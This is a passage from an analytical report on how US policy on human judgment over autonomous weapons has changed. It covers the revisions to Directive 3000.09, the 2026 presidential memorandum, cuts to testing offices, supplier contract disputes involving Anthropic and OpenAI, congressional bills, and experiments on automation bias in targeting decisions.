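| Military operations | Officers spend less time on each target and catch a smaller share of errors | A force restores a human check after a mistake and keeps it when the pressure returns |

One lasting reversal would refute the claim that erosion is inevitable, but not the weaker claim that human influence tends to decline unless somebody measures and protects it. To test the weaker claim, researchers would need to compare many decisions over time, including cases where commanders had good military reasons to reduce the human role and chose not to.

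Rejection rates are easy to calculate, but without an independent measure of the software's accuracy, they are weak evidence of how well officers catch its mistakes. Suppose officers reject one of 100 targets. If the software was wrong about only that target, they caught every mistake, but if it was wrong about ten, they caught at most one, and their review did little to protect the people at the other nine.

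## How the American rules have been rewritten since 2012

The Pentagon has rewritten its directive on autonomous weapons once, in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to do so again. The 2023 rewrite hardly changed the central requirement, for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but tightened some surrounding clauses and loosened others. Since 2025 the bigger changes have been to the offices that test weapons and the organisations that buy them, which can't be seen by comparing texts.

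### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. An amendment in 2017 only updated official titles and references. The Department of Defense must update, renew or cancel each directive every ten years, as Kahn explains, so a decision was due by the end of 2022 even if nobody wanted to change the policy. The table compares the 2012 text with its replacement.

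| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Stricter |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A type of target does not count as a group | Stricter |
| Changes to an approved weapon | General duty to get approval for uses outside the exemptions | New reviews if the change is substantial | Stricter |
| AI | No mention | Ethical principles and extra tests | Stricter |
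| Uncrewed craft that lose contact | Semi-autonomous weapons must not pick new targets | No equivalent clause | Looser |
| Exemptions for defensive weapons | Defence of crewed bases and craft | Adds defence of uncrewed craft, and defence from a distance | Looser |
| Waiver of senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception | Looser |
| Military officer who must approve | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman | Lower rank |

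The Department of Defense tightened its rules in 2023 by defining a target group. The 2012 text allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "specific target groups" that an operator had selected, but did not explain the phrase, so a service could have argued that all enemy tanks of one model were a group. The new definition ruled this out. The brigade that gradually gives up its officers' role would cross this limit when its officers stopped choosing vehicles from a list and began authorising attacks on any tank in an area. The firmest limit in American policy therefore dates only from 2023, so the policy has not loosened steadily.

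The most worrying deletion in the 2023 text is a rule about lost radio links. The 2012 text required designers to ensure that when an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle lost contact, its semi-autonomous weapons would engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone designed to select and attack targets by itself after losing contact still needs senior review, because it has an autonomous mode. But designers no longer have a specific duty to stop a drone from doing this by accident, only the general duty to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels. Jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones more autonomy, so the old clause covered the situation in which the human role was most likely to disappear.

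The exemptions from senior review also grew. In 2012 an operator-supervised weapon was exempt only if it defended a crewed base from nearby, or a crewed vehicle or ship from on board. The 2023 text also exempts "networked defense", in which the weapon can be some distance from whatever it protects, and weapons that defend uncrewed craft. This second exemption will cover more weapons as the armed forces buy more uncrewed craft, even if the text stays the same.

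The 2012 text named three officials who could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review, joined by "and", which suggests that they had to ask together. The 2023 text names four, joined by "or". It also dropped the words that exempted the legal review from the waiver. That deletion probably has little practical effect, because another clause still requires the services to legally review any autonomous weapon they buy or modify. After a waiver, though, the senior officials would not have to confirm that the legal review was complete.

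Commentators have paid more attention to the removal of the word "human". The 2012 definitions referred to a "human operator" and to "human control" over the selection of targets. The 2023 definitions refer to an "operator" and to "operator control". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that, as autonomous technology develops, removing "human" changes the definition of an autonomous weapon. Scharre had written that the core of the definition was the same, which is true of the current text, since both versions define an operator as a person. But the meaning now depends more on the glossary's definition of "operator". If a later revision changed that one line to include software, it would change the meaning of every clause that relies on the word.

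The net effect of the rewrite depends on the weapon. The rules are clearer and stricter than in 2012 for drones sent to hunt tanks in a valley, but looser for a gun that defends an uncrewed ship. One revision in a decade is too few to establish a trend.

### Clarification or an easier path

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He later said that "every change we made to the directive was a response to a question". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon article republished by ASDNews, said that the core of the directive was unchanged. It attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment.

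Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the new version "seems designed to facilitate" bringing autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Experts cited by Breaking Defense thought it would make them easier to approve.

Both sides could be right, because people inside the Pentagon had believed the old text was stricter than it was. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said that existing policy did not let the military take people out of the loop and that a person had to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cited the remark as an example of senior officers misreading the directive.

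An officer who believed this might never propose a weapon that picks its own targets. The same officer might propose one after seeing a flow chart that leads to approval, even if no requirement had been relaxed. Some of the restraint before 2023 may have come from this mistake, and correcting it could reduce the human role without any change of policy. A clearer process also helps oversight, since a service can no longer plausibly say that it didn't know a review was necessary.

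Outsiders cannot tell whether more weapons have been submitted for review since then. In October 2023, DefenseScoop (2023) found officials following a "seemingly de facto standard" of not discussing which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Four years earlier, a spokesperson had said that no weapon had yet needed review. The public lost access to this information because officials changed their practice, a change that appears in neither version of the directive.

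### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive, which the department must review every year.

As of December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive was publicly known. The January 2023 text, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) had described in March as the latest, was still the newest available. It cannot yet be compared clause by clause with the 2026 version.

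The delay is weak evidence of a dispute. Ninety days is only about 60 working days, and the department's standard timetable allows 160 working days for a reissued directive. That would run into January 2027 if counted from June 5. The department could also have issued a text without publishing it, although it cleared both earlier versions for public release.

NSPM-11 gives the drafters of the update little guidance on the human role. The phrase "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy of speeding up the use of AI, removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making systems reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

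The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so people will remain answerable for attacks, including any they cannot control.

The definition of "controllability" comes closest to a standard for human involvement. It means the ability to monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action" when necessary. People would presumably do the monitoring, but the definition doesn't specify who, or whether the correction has to come before any harm. An operator who aborts a strike on a bus would meet the definition, but arguably so would an engineer who adjusts the software after studying the wreckage the next morning.

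The 2023 directive is more precise on this point, because its AI principles require the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. Adding controllability to that principle would make the rules slightly stronger, but replacing the principle with controllability might allow a weapon that nobody can switch off in time.

NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, to deal with "sensitive national security issues". An annex could hold details that would help an enemy, such as how a weapon responds to jamming. It could also loosen the public rules, and outsiders would have no way to check. Congress might still learn of a change, because the law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees when the directive itself changes. It is less clear whether the secretary would have to report a change made only in a presidential annex.

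A yearly revision cycle is much more frequent than the ten-year rule required. CSIS describes the annual review as putting the directive on a fixed cycle for the first time, which isn't quite right because the ten-year rule already set one. Yearly revision would let officials close gaps quickly, for example by extending the directive to targeting software, but frequent small edits could also add up to the erosion that critics describe. Detecting that would require comparing every new version with the 2012 and 2023 texts as well as with the version before it.

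Four points would be worth checking first in a new version:

- whether an operator still has to be a person
- whether a type of target still falls outside the definition of a target group
- whether weapons still need limits on time and area
- which weapons escape senior review, and who can waive it for the rest.

Early reactions to NSPM-11 differed sharply. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed its call for updated military policies and more technical staff. On weapons, neither could judge much beyond the order to write a new policy, because that policy did not exist yet.

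### Senator Gallego's questions

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He was concerned about any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. He asked for answers to six questions by June 26:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by software that recommends targets?
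2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied bases and airspace?
3. How is it balancing speed against the risk that adversaries will manipulate these systems into causing such incidents?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Have allies been told about autonomous weapons in, or passing through, their territory?
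6. Which civilian-harm staff are working on these risks, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for autonomous weapons, have any of its own?

It is unclear whether Hegseth replied, and a letter from one senator does not compel an answer.

The questions are well chosen for a Pentagon audience because they present weak safeguards as a danger to American troops and bases. They also treat targeting software as part of the problem, although the directive may not cover it. But none of the six is about what a person will have to decide or how much time they will have. The department could answer all of them fully without explaining what "appropriate levels of human judgment" will mean in the new text.

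### What the rescinded guidance had required

NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024 "and associated guidance". AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises NSM-25 as prioritising safety, security and talent, and setting up frameworks for governing AI.

The guidance that mattered most for attacks was a companion White House document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It barred agencies from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and train its operators.

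The Trump administration has since repeated the nuclear commitment elsewhere. The rule on casualty estimates may be the greater loss, because it applied to software that advises people, which the directive does not clearly cover. An officer who approves a target relies heavily on the estimate of how many civilians are nearby. If software greatly underestimates that number, the officer may approve a strike they would otherwise have refused, and requiring human approval will not have prevented the mistake. The department's AI principles still call for testing and appropriate judgment, but only in general terms.

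NSPM-11 also set a 90-day deadline for a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems. The new policy is supposed to match the rules for AI in other government systems as far as appropriate. Those rules are unlikely to cover estimates of deaths from an air strike, so the drafters would have to add any requirement for them. The old guidance lapsed immediately, before the new policy was due.

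This is a clear case of officials removing a written safeguard, and it did not require them to alter a word of Directive 3000.09.

### Fewer people to test and investigate

The 2023 directive expanded the duties of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently checks whether weapons perform under realistic conditions. In both versions, the director oversees test standards and evaluates whether weapons have met them. Under the 2023 version, the director also sets standards for collecting data and monitoring weapons after they enter service, and approves operational and live-fire test plans for autonomous weapons in the largest programmes.

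In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. He argued that much of its work was redundant. The directive's wording on testing did not change, so the office formally kept its longer list of duties.

Staff numbers are an imperfect measure of oversight, because the services do most of the testing themselves and a small office could concentrate on the few weapons that pick their own targets. No public evidence links the cuts to a badly tested autonomous weapon. But monitoring weapons after fielding, which might reveal that officers were rushing their checks, takes staff. An office with too few people would probably prioritize the test plans it has to sign and spend less time studying how units use a weapon years later.

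When a strike kills the wrong people, the staff who investigate civilian harm are well placed to find out whether the officer who approved it had a realistic chance of noticing the error. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued a department-wide policy on preventing and responding to such harm (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*). In 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon moved to close the offices built up to do that work. That is the background to Gallego's last question, about whether anyone was still assigned to the risks from autonomous weapons.

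Cuts like these are harder for Congress and the public to contest than a rewritten clause, because the law requires the secretary to explain changes to the directive but not reductions in the staff who enforce it. A future secretary could rebuild both offices without revising the directive, but replacing experienced testers and investigators would take longer than rewriting a paragraph.

### New organisations built for speed

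While those offices shrank, the Pentagon created others to get autonomous systems into service faster. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had issued a memo setting up a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. According to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, the manager directs all work to develop, buy, field and sustain uncrewed and autonomous systems. The manager's authority to give orders covers smaller uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, most uncrewed surface vessels and the AI that runs them, but excludes the largest existing programmes.

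This arrangement breaks no rule, but it puts pressure on senior review in two ways. Deputy secretaries have always had to weigh speed against caution, but the manager responsible for fielding these systems now reports directly to the deputy secretary, who can waive the review in cases of urgent need. The manager also gets administrative support from the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, who is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

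The largest of the new bodies, the Autonomous Warfare Command, is still being built. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run operations. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities," meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and manage careers.

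An internal memo of November 30, obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, set out the timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Instruct the services to create career fields for robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate its first permanent commander |
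| October 1, 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons that hit them. As Vincent quotes it, the statement does not mention human judgment. Mission statements are not where safeguards would usually appear, and the directive would bind the command anyway. But the statement does indicate what the new commander's superiors will measure.

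A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which gives legislators a chance to attach conditions about human involvement. The memo weakens that leverage somewhat, because it says that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth can delegate only the powers he already has, so he could not create the full command this way, but much of the work might begin without a vote.

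The current directive, issued in 2023, also has no clause that would require the head of an Autonomous Warfare Command to test the drones it developed, submit them for senior review and certify their operators. It gives those duties to the services, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command. Other combatant commanders have a shorter list of duties, mainly to use weapons as approved and not to modify them without permission. Any autonomous weapon the new command developed would still need senior approval unless it was exempt. The pending revision could close the gap by giving the new command the same duties as Special Operations Command.

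## Contracts and statutes as firmer safeguards

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive and reorganise the offices behind it largely on its own, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract and a vote in Congress to change a statute. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, but this did not bind anyone else, and other companies accepted looser terms. A Senate committee voted the same year to put parts of the directive into law. The committee's text would be stricter than the directive in several places, but it relies on the same undefined phrase about human judgment.

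### The "any lawful use" policy

AI companies usually set rules on how customers may use their models, and a contract can make those rules binding on a government. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy to prevent this. It would require suppliers to let the department put their models to "any lawful use" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The order also implied that officials would reassess the department's own earlier restraints.

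"Lawful" is a low standard for human involvement, because the law of war does not expressly require a person to approve each target and the directive is an internal policy. Suppose the department used a commercial model to choose drone targets across a valley, with nobody approving the attacks. This could be lawful if the drones reliably distinguished tanks from tractors. The directive would require senior review first, but if a later secretary abolished that review, a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" would have no separate ground to object.

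### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon wanted to remove Anthropic's bans on using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

The limit on weapons would have allowed an officer to approve targets from a list that Claude had ranked, however little time the officer spent on each one. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. But he did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and he offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve the models. The limit may not last, since Anthropic could lift it once its models got better.

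When Anthropic would not give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. By law, that label is for suppliers that an enemy could use to sabotage government systems, and it can bar other contractors from using the supplier's products in their defence work. Liang calls the Pentagon's measures coercive and unprecedented.

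Anthropic sued in two courts, and the early rulings differed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled whether the government may treat a supplier's refusal as a security risk.

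The government mainly argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, because voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. It also argued that a supplier should not be able to overrule a commander during an operation. Officials added that they had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. A practical concern also supports the government's position, since the department would struggle to run a dozen suppliers' software as one system if each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses.

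The companies argue that a developer often knows better than its customer where a model fails, and that no company has a general duty to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. On this view, a company that refuses does not overrule anyone, because the Pentagon can still buy from a competitor.

The government has the better argument about who should make policy. That is a reason to end its contract with Anthropic and find another supplier, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic is a danger to national security. The officials' assurance about autonomous weapons also weakens their position. If the Pentagon did not want to use Claude in such weapons, a clause forbidding it would barely have constrained the department, and a later secretary could not have dropped it without Anthropic's consent.

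### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted the lawful-use standard.

By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The agreement cites the January 2023 directive by date. OpenAI said that this held the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if officials loosened them later.

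The wording can also be read differently. The dated reference appears in a passage about testing, while the restriction on weapons refers to department policy in general. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the restriction depends on whatever policy is in force when officers use the model. The parties might never have to settle the point, because they can amend the contract in private.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the clause protects less than it appears to. The 2023 directive does not require a person to control each engagement, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review. A restriction that applies only where policy requires human control may therefore apply to very few weapons. Locking in the 2023 text would have some value because it would preserve the duty to test and perhaps the review, but it would not create a requirement for human control of each engagement.

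OpenAI's technical conditions may offer more protection. The company said it would supply its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety controls in place and involve security-cleared staff. Cloud-only supply makes it hard to build a model into a weapon, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a data centre. It does not stop the model from being used in headquarters software that recommends targets to officers.

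NSPM-11 tends to support the government's side of this dispute. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command, which is hard to reconcile with a supplier reserving the right to forbid particular operations.

A more basic weakness of contracts as a safeguard is that each one covers a single company's products, so a limit that one supplier insists on gives the department a reason to use another. On classified networks, the supplier may see little of what officers do with its model, and outsiders see nothing. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep a limit under heavy pressure from its government, but also that one company's limit does little to constrain a customer with several suppliers.

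### What Congress has already enacted

The statutes in force mostly require the Pentagon to report. Besides giving the 30-day notice of changes to the directive, it must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. That requirement comes from the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy and spending limits.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the defence committees, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long officials expect it to last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that the section also gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis. LawAI, a research institute, considers the waiver provision one of the act's most important for the government's oversight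 of AI.

The directive sets no expiry date for waivers, and the duty to state an expected duration partly fills that gap. If a waiver is expected to last six months, a committee can ask in the seventh month why it is still in force, but cannot cancel it. The duty also doesn't cover weapons that never needed a waiver. If officers approve 40 targets in two minutes for a semi-autonomous drone, the department doesn't have to report this under the duty, because no waiver was involved.

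Congress has also legislated on AI in nuclear command. The fiscal 2025 act states, as US policy, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition, and it is narrower than the promise the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, which also covered the steps that inform the decision.

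### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) called this the committee's first attempt to regulate the area. Most of the text follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it meant the safeguards to accompany rapid adoption.

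The table sets the text, as Liang summarises it, beside the directive.

| Subject | Senate committee text, June 2026 | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The department must ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels" | Designs must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels" |
| Responsibility | Design and use must let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | People must act "with appropriate care" |
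| Intervention | Operators can supervise, intervene or terminate, with fail-safes for manual control | Ability to "disengage or deactivate"; stepping in is essential only to operator-supervised weapons |
| Target selection | Records of the data and logic | Staff must be able to inspect the technology and data sources |
| Failures | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Monitoring of weapons in service |
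| Senior review | The existing process becomes law | The process is department policy |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one | No specific rule |

The directive requires engineers to make human judgment possible, whereas the Senate text would require the department to ensure that people exercise it. If an officer had good controls but approved every strike by reflex, the department could comply with the directive and still violate the Senate text. Bloomberg Tax describes the text as essentially banning lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This description makes the text sound firmer than it is, because the department would still decide what level was appropriate.

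The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" came from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who added a provision to the defense bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Read alone, the phrase is a weak safeguard, like the British ministry's "the accountable actor", because a person can be responsible without having control.

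The more useful part of Kelly's proposal is its scope. His own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), applies to any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates. That would include software that recommends targets, even if it is not part of a weapon. According to Bloomberg Tax, the committee text also covers both the military's autonomous weapons and its AI. If the final law is as broad, it would close the directive's gap around targeting software.

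A law requiring every covered system to allow supervision and intervention would, on its face, ban the unsupervised weapons that the directive allows. The brigade that dropped its officers' veto would then be breaking the law.

The requirement would be hard to apply literally. Many missiles cannot receive a stop order after launch, and jamming may block one sent to a drone. Lawmakers would have to exempt such weapons or accept a fail-safe that works without a person, such as a timer that ends the attack. A fail-safe limits the damage but lets a machine perform the step that the clause seems to give to an operator.

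**Records of target selection** would help investigators more than any other item. If software lists a farm vehicle as a missile launcher and an officer approves the target, a record of the data and logic could show whether the warning signs were visible. To determine whether the officer checked for them, an investigator would also need to know how long the officer had and what was on the screen. The requirement, as Liang describes it, covers the machine's selection but not the human check.

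Near misses matter in the incident repository because an officer who catches an error prevents the harm that would normally start an investigation. By counting near misses alongside failures, the department could begin to estimate how often the software is wrong and how often people notice, which would make rejection rates much more informative. But units would be reporting their own mistakes, and officers could not report errors they never noticed.

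The text also relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The office had already lost about half its staff under Hegseth, so Congress could give it a legal duty it lacked the people to perform.

A separate section, from a bill by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Some worry that officers who only confirm a machine's recommendations lose the ability to judge them, and the assessment could give Congress its first systematic evidence on this.

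The draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Legislators from both parties sought such a ban in 2023. This provision is the clearest in the draft because it applies to a specific decision and allows no adjustment for context.

The launch ban also requires the least of the Pentagon, since no president has an obvious reason to hand over the launch decision to AI. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The launch ban would not cover warning software either.

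### Rules that name a task

Several members of Congress proposed bills that said more about what a person must do. The most concrete came from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Tom Barrett. Their Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt.

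The word "or" makes that requirement easy to meet, because a distant supervisor might count as oversight. A second, much stronger clause would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI for five years after the bill became law. Two months later, American and Russian diplomats helped remove a similar requirement, to review AI-identified targets, from the UN text.

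The clause directly addresses automation bias, because it gives an officer a second source to check the machine against. An auditor could also see whether the check took place. But sensors increasingly use AI to clean up and label their images, so officials would have to decide what still counts as a non-AI source. The check would also take time. The five-year limit suggests that the clause's sponsors expected either better software or a new debate.

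Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, takes another approach. It would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", and it includes a clause on accountable individuals for each system. Covering semi-autonomous weapons matters because the directive exempts most of them from senior review. But the bill's wording still describes a weapon system, so a program that ranks targets on a separate server might fall outside it, as it may fall outside the directive.

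The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, argues for a statute on the grounds that the level of command at which the department places the authority to use lethal force determines who must answer for it, so people must remain accountable. This argument supports a rule about accountability, but not necessarily one about control.

The House's version of the defence act gave the Pentagon more freedom than the Senate's. It told the department to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems and to consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but specified the result in less detail. It was ambitious in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the bill's drafters wanted limits on autonomous weapons to extend to mission planning and target selection, because they worried about AI-generated target lists. But the department would still write the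 policy, and the secretary could revise it again the following year.

### The negotiated text of December 2026

A vote to begin debate on the Senate bill, which contained the committee's provisions, failed 50 to 46 on July 14, with Democrats voting against it, according to MeriTalk. The House passed its version eight days later, and negotiators then combined it with the Senate committee's draft.

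The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on December 8. Their announcement does not specify which of the committee's provisions on autonomous weapons survived or whether the negotiators added a waiver, so everything in the June draft, including the nuclear launch ban, should be read as a proposal. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the act.

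When the negotiated text came out, both chambers still had to approve it and the president had to sign it before it could become law. It authorises $1.141 trillion in discretionary spending, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

Parts of the bill encourage autonomy or at least provide for it. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels" and standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. With more unmanned vessels, more weapons could fall under the directive's exemption for defending uncrewed craft. Another section covers the deputy directors of the operational testing office and the availability of its annual reports.

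A waiver clause would matter more than small changes to the wording of the Senate provisions. If the secretary could set aside the requirement for intervention whenever this was necessary for national security, the statute would work much like the directive, which already allows waivers for urgent military need. A waiver that expired after a few months, covered one named weapon and required a report to Congress would leave most of the safeguard in place.

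### What a law adds when its main term is undefined

If Congress enacted only the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", a secretary could no longer delete them, nor could a president by memorandum. But the department would still decide what was appropriate, so it could reduce the human role and claim to be obeying the law.

Courts would probably not enforce the statute. A person who objects to a weapons policy usually has to show that it has injured them before a federal court will hear the case. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess military decisions, and much of the evidence would be secret. Enforcement would instead depend on the committees that control the department's budget and the auditors who work for Congress.

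Even vague wording would help those enforcers. A department can excuse a departure from its own policy as flexibility, as British officials can when they "tailor" their rulebook, but it can waive a statute only if the statute allows it. Congress could also withhold funding for a weapon until officials explained how its operators exercised judgment. Whether it would is uncertain, because the members who would have to act have often supported fielding weapons faster.

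Putting the phrase into law could backfire. Officials could say that Congress had considered the standard and chosen not to define it, which would make it look as if legislators had approved a minimal human role. Opponents of a clearer rule might later argue that the law already dealt with the problem. This objection is reasonable against a statute that contains only the phrase, but much weaker against one that also requires records, a means of intervention and reports of near misses, because each of those can be checked without agreeing on what "appropriate" means.

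Congress could make the phrase more useful by requiring the department to record the human role for each weapon and each targeting program, and to notify the defence committees before reducing that role. This would not require a single definition that covers every weapon, so a ship's gun and a headquarters program could have very different standards. The brigade that cut the time its officers had for each vehicle to three seconds would have to report the change, even though the drones stayed in the same legal class.

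## Experiments on people who supervise machines

A law requiring the Pentagon to report reductions in the human role is useful only if the people in that role affect the outcome. Researchers have tested this by giving people tasks, such as telling enemy aircraft from friendly ones, with advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong. In some experiments, participants gave up correct decisions about whom to kill because a machine disagreed at random, while in others, military cadets mostly resisted the machine's mistakes. Much of the difference seems to come from whether people had any way to check the advice.

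In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people discount a machine's advice despite good evidence for relying on it. Either can make human oversight worse.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the worst results for human oversight, from two simulations of drone warfare. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

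| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants knew that the robot could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 68 percent of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

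Participants had full authority over every missile but still often gave up correct answers when the robot disagreed. They had some reason to defer, because they were unsure of what they had glimpsed, could not look at the marked image again, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military targeting, but an officer who sees only a software recommendation and a few seconds of video may be in a similar position.

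### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

People did much better when they could check the answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 percent of the time.

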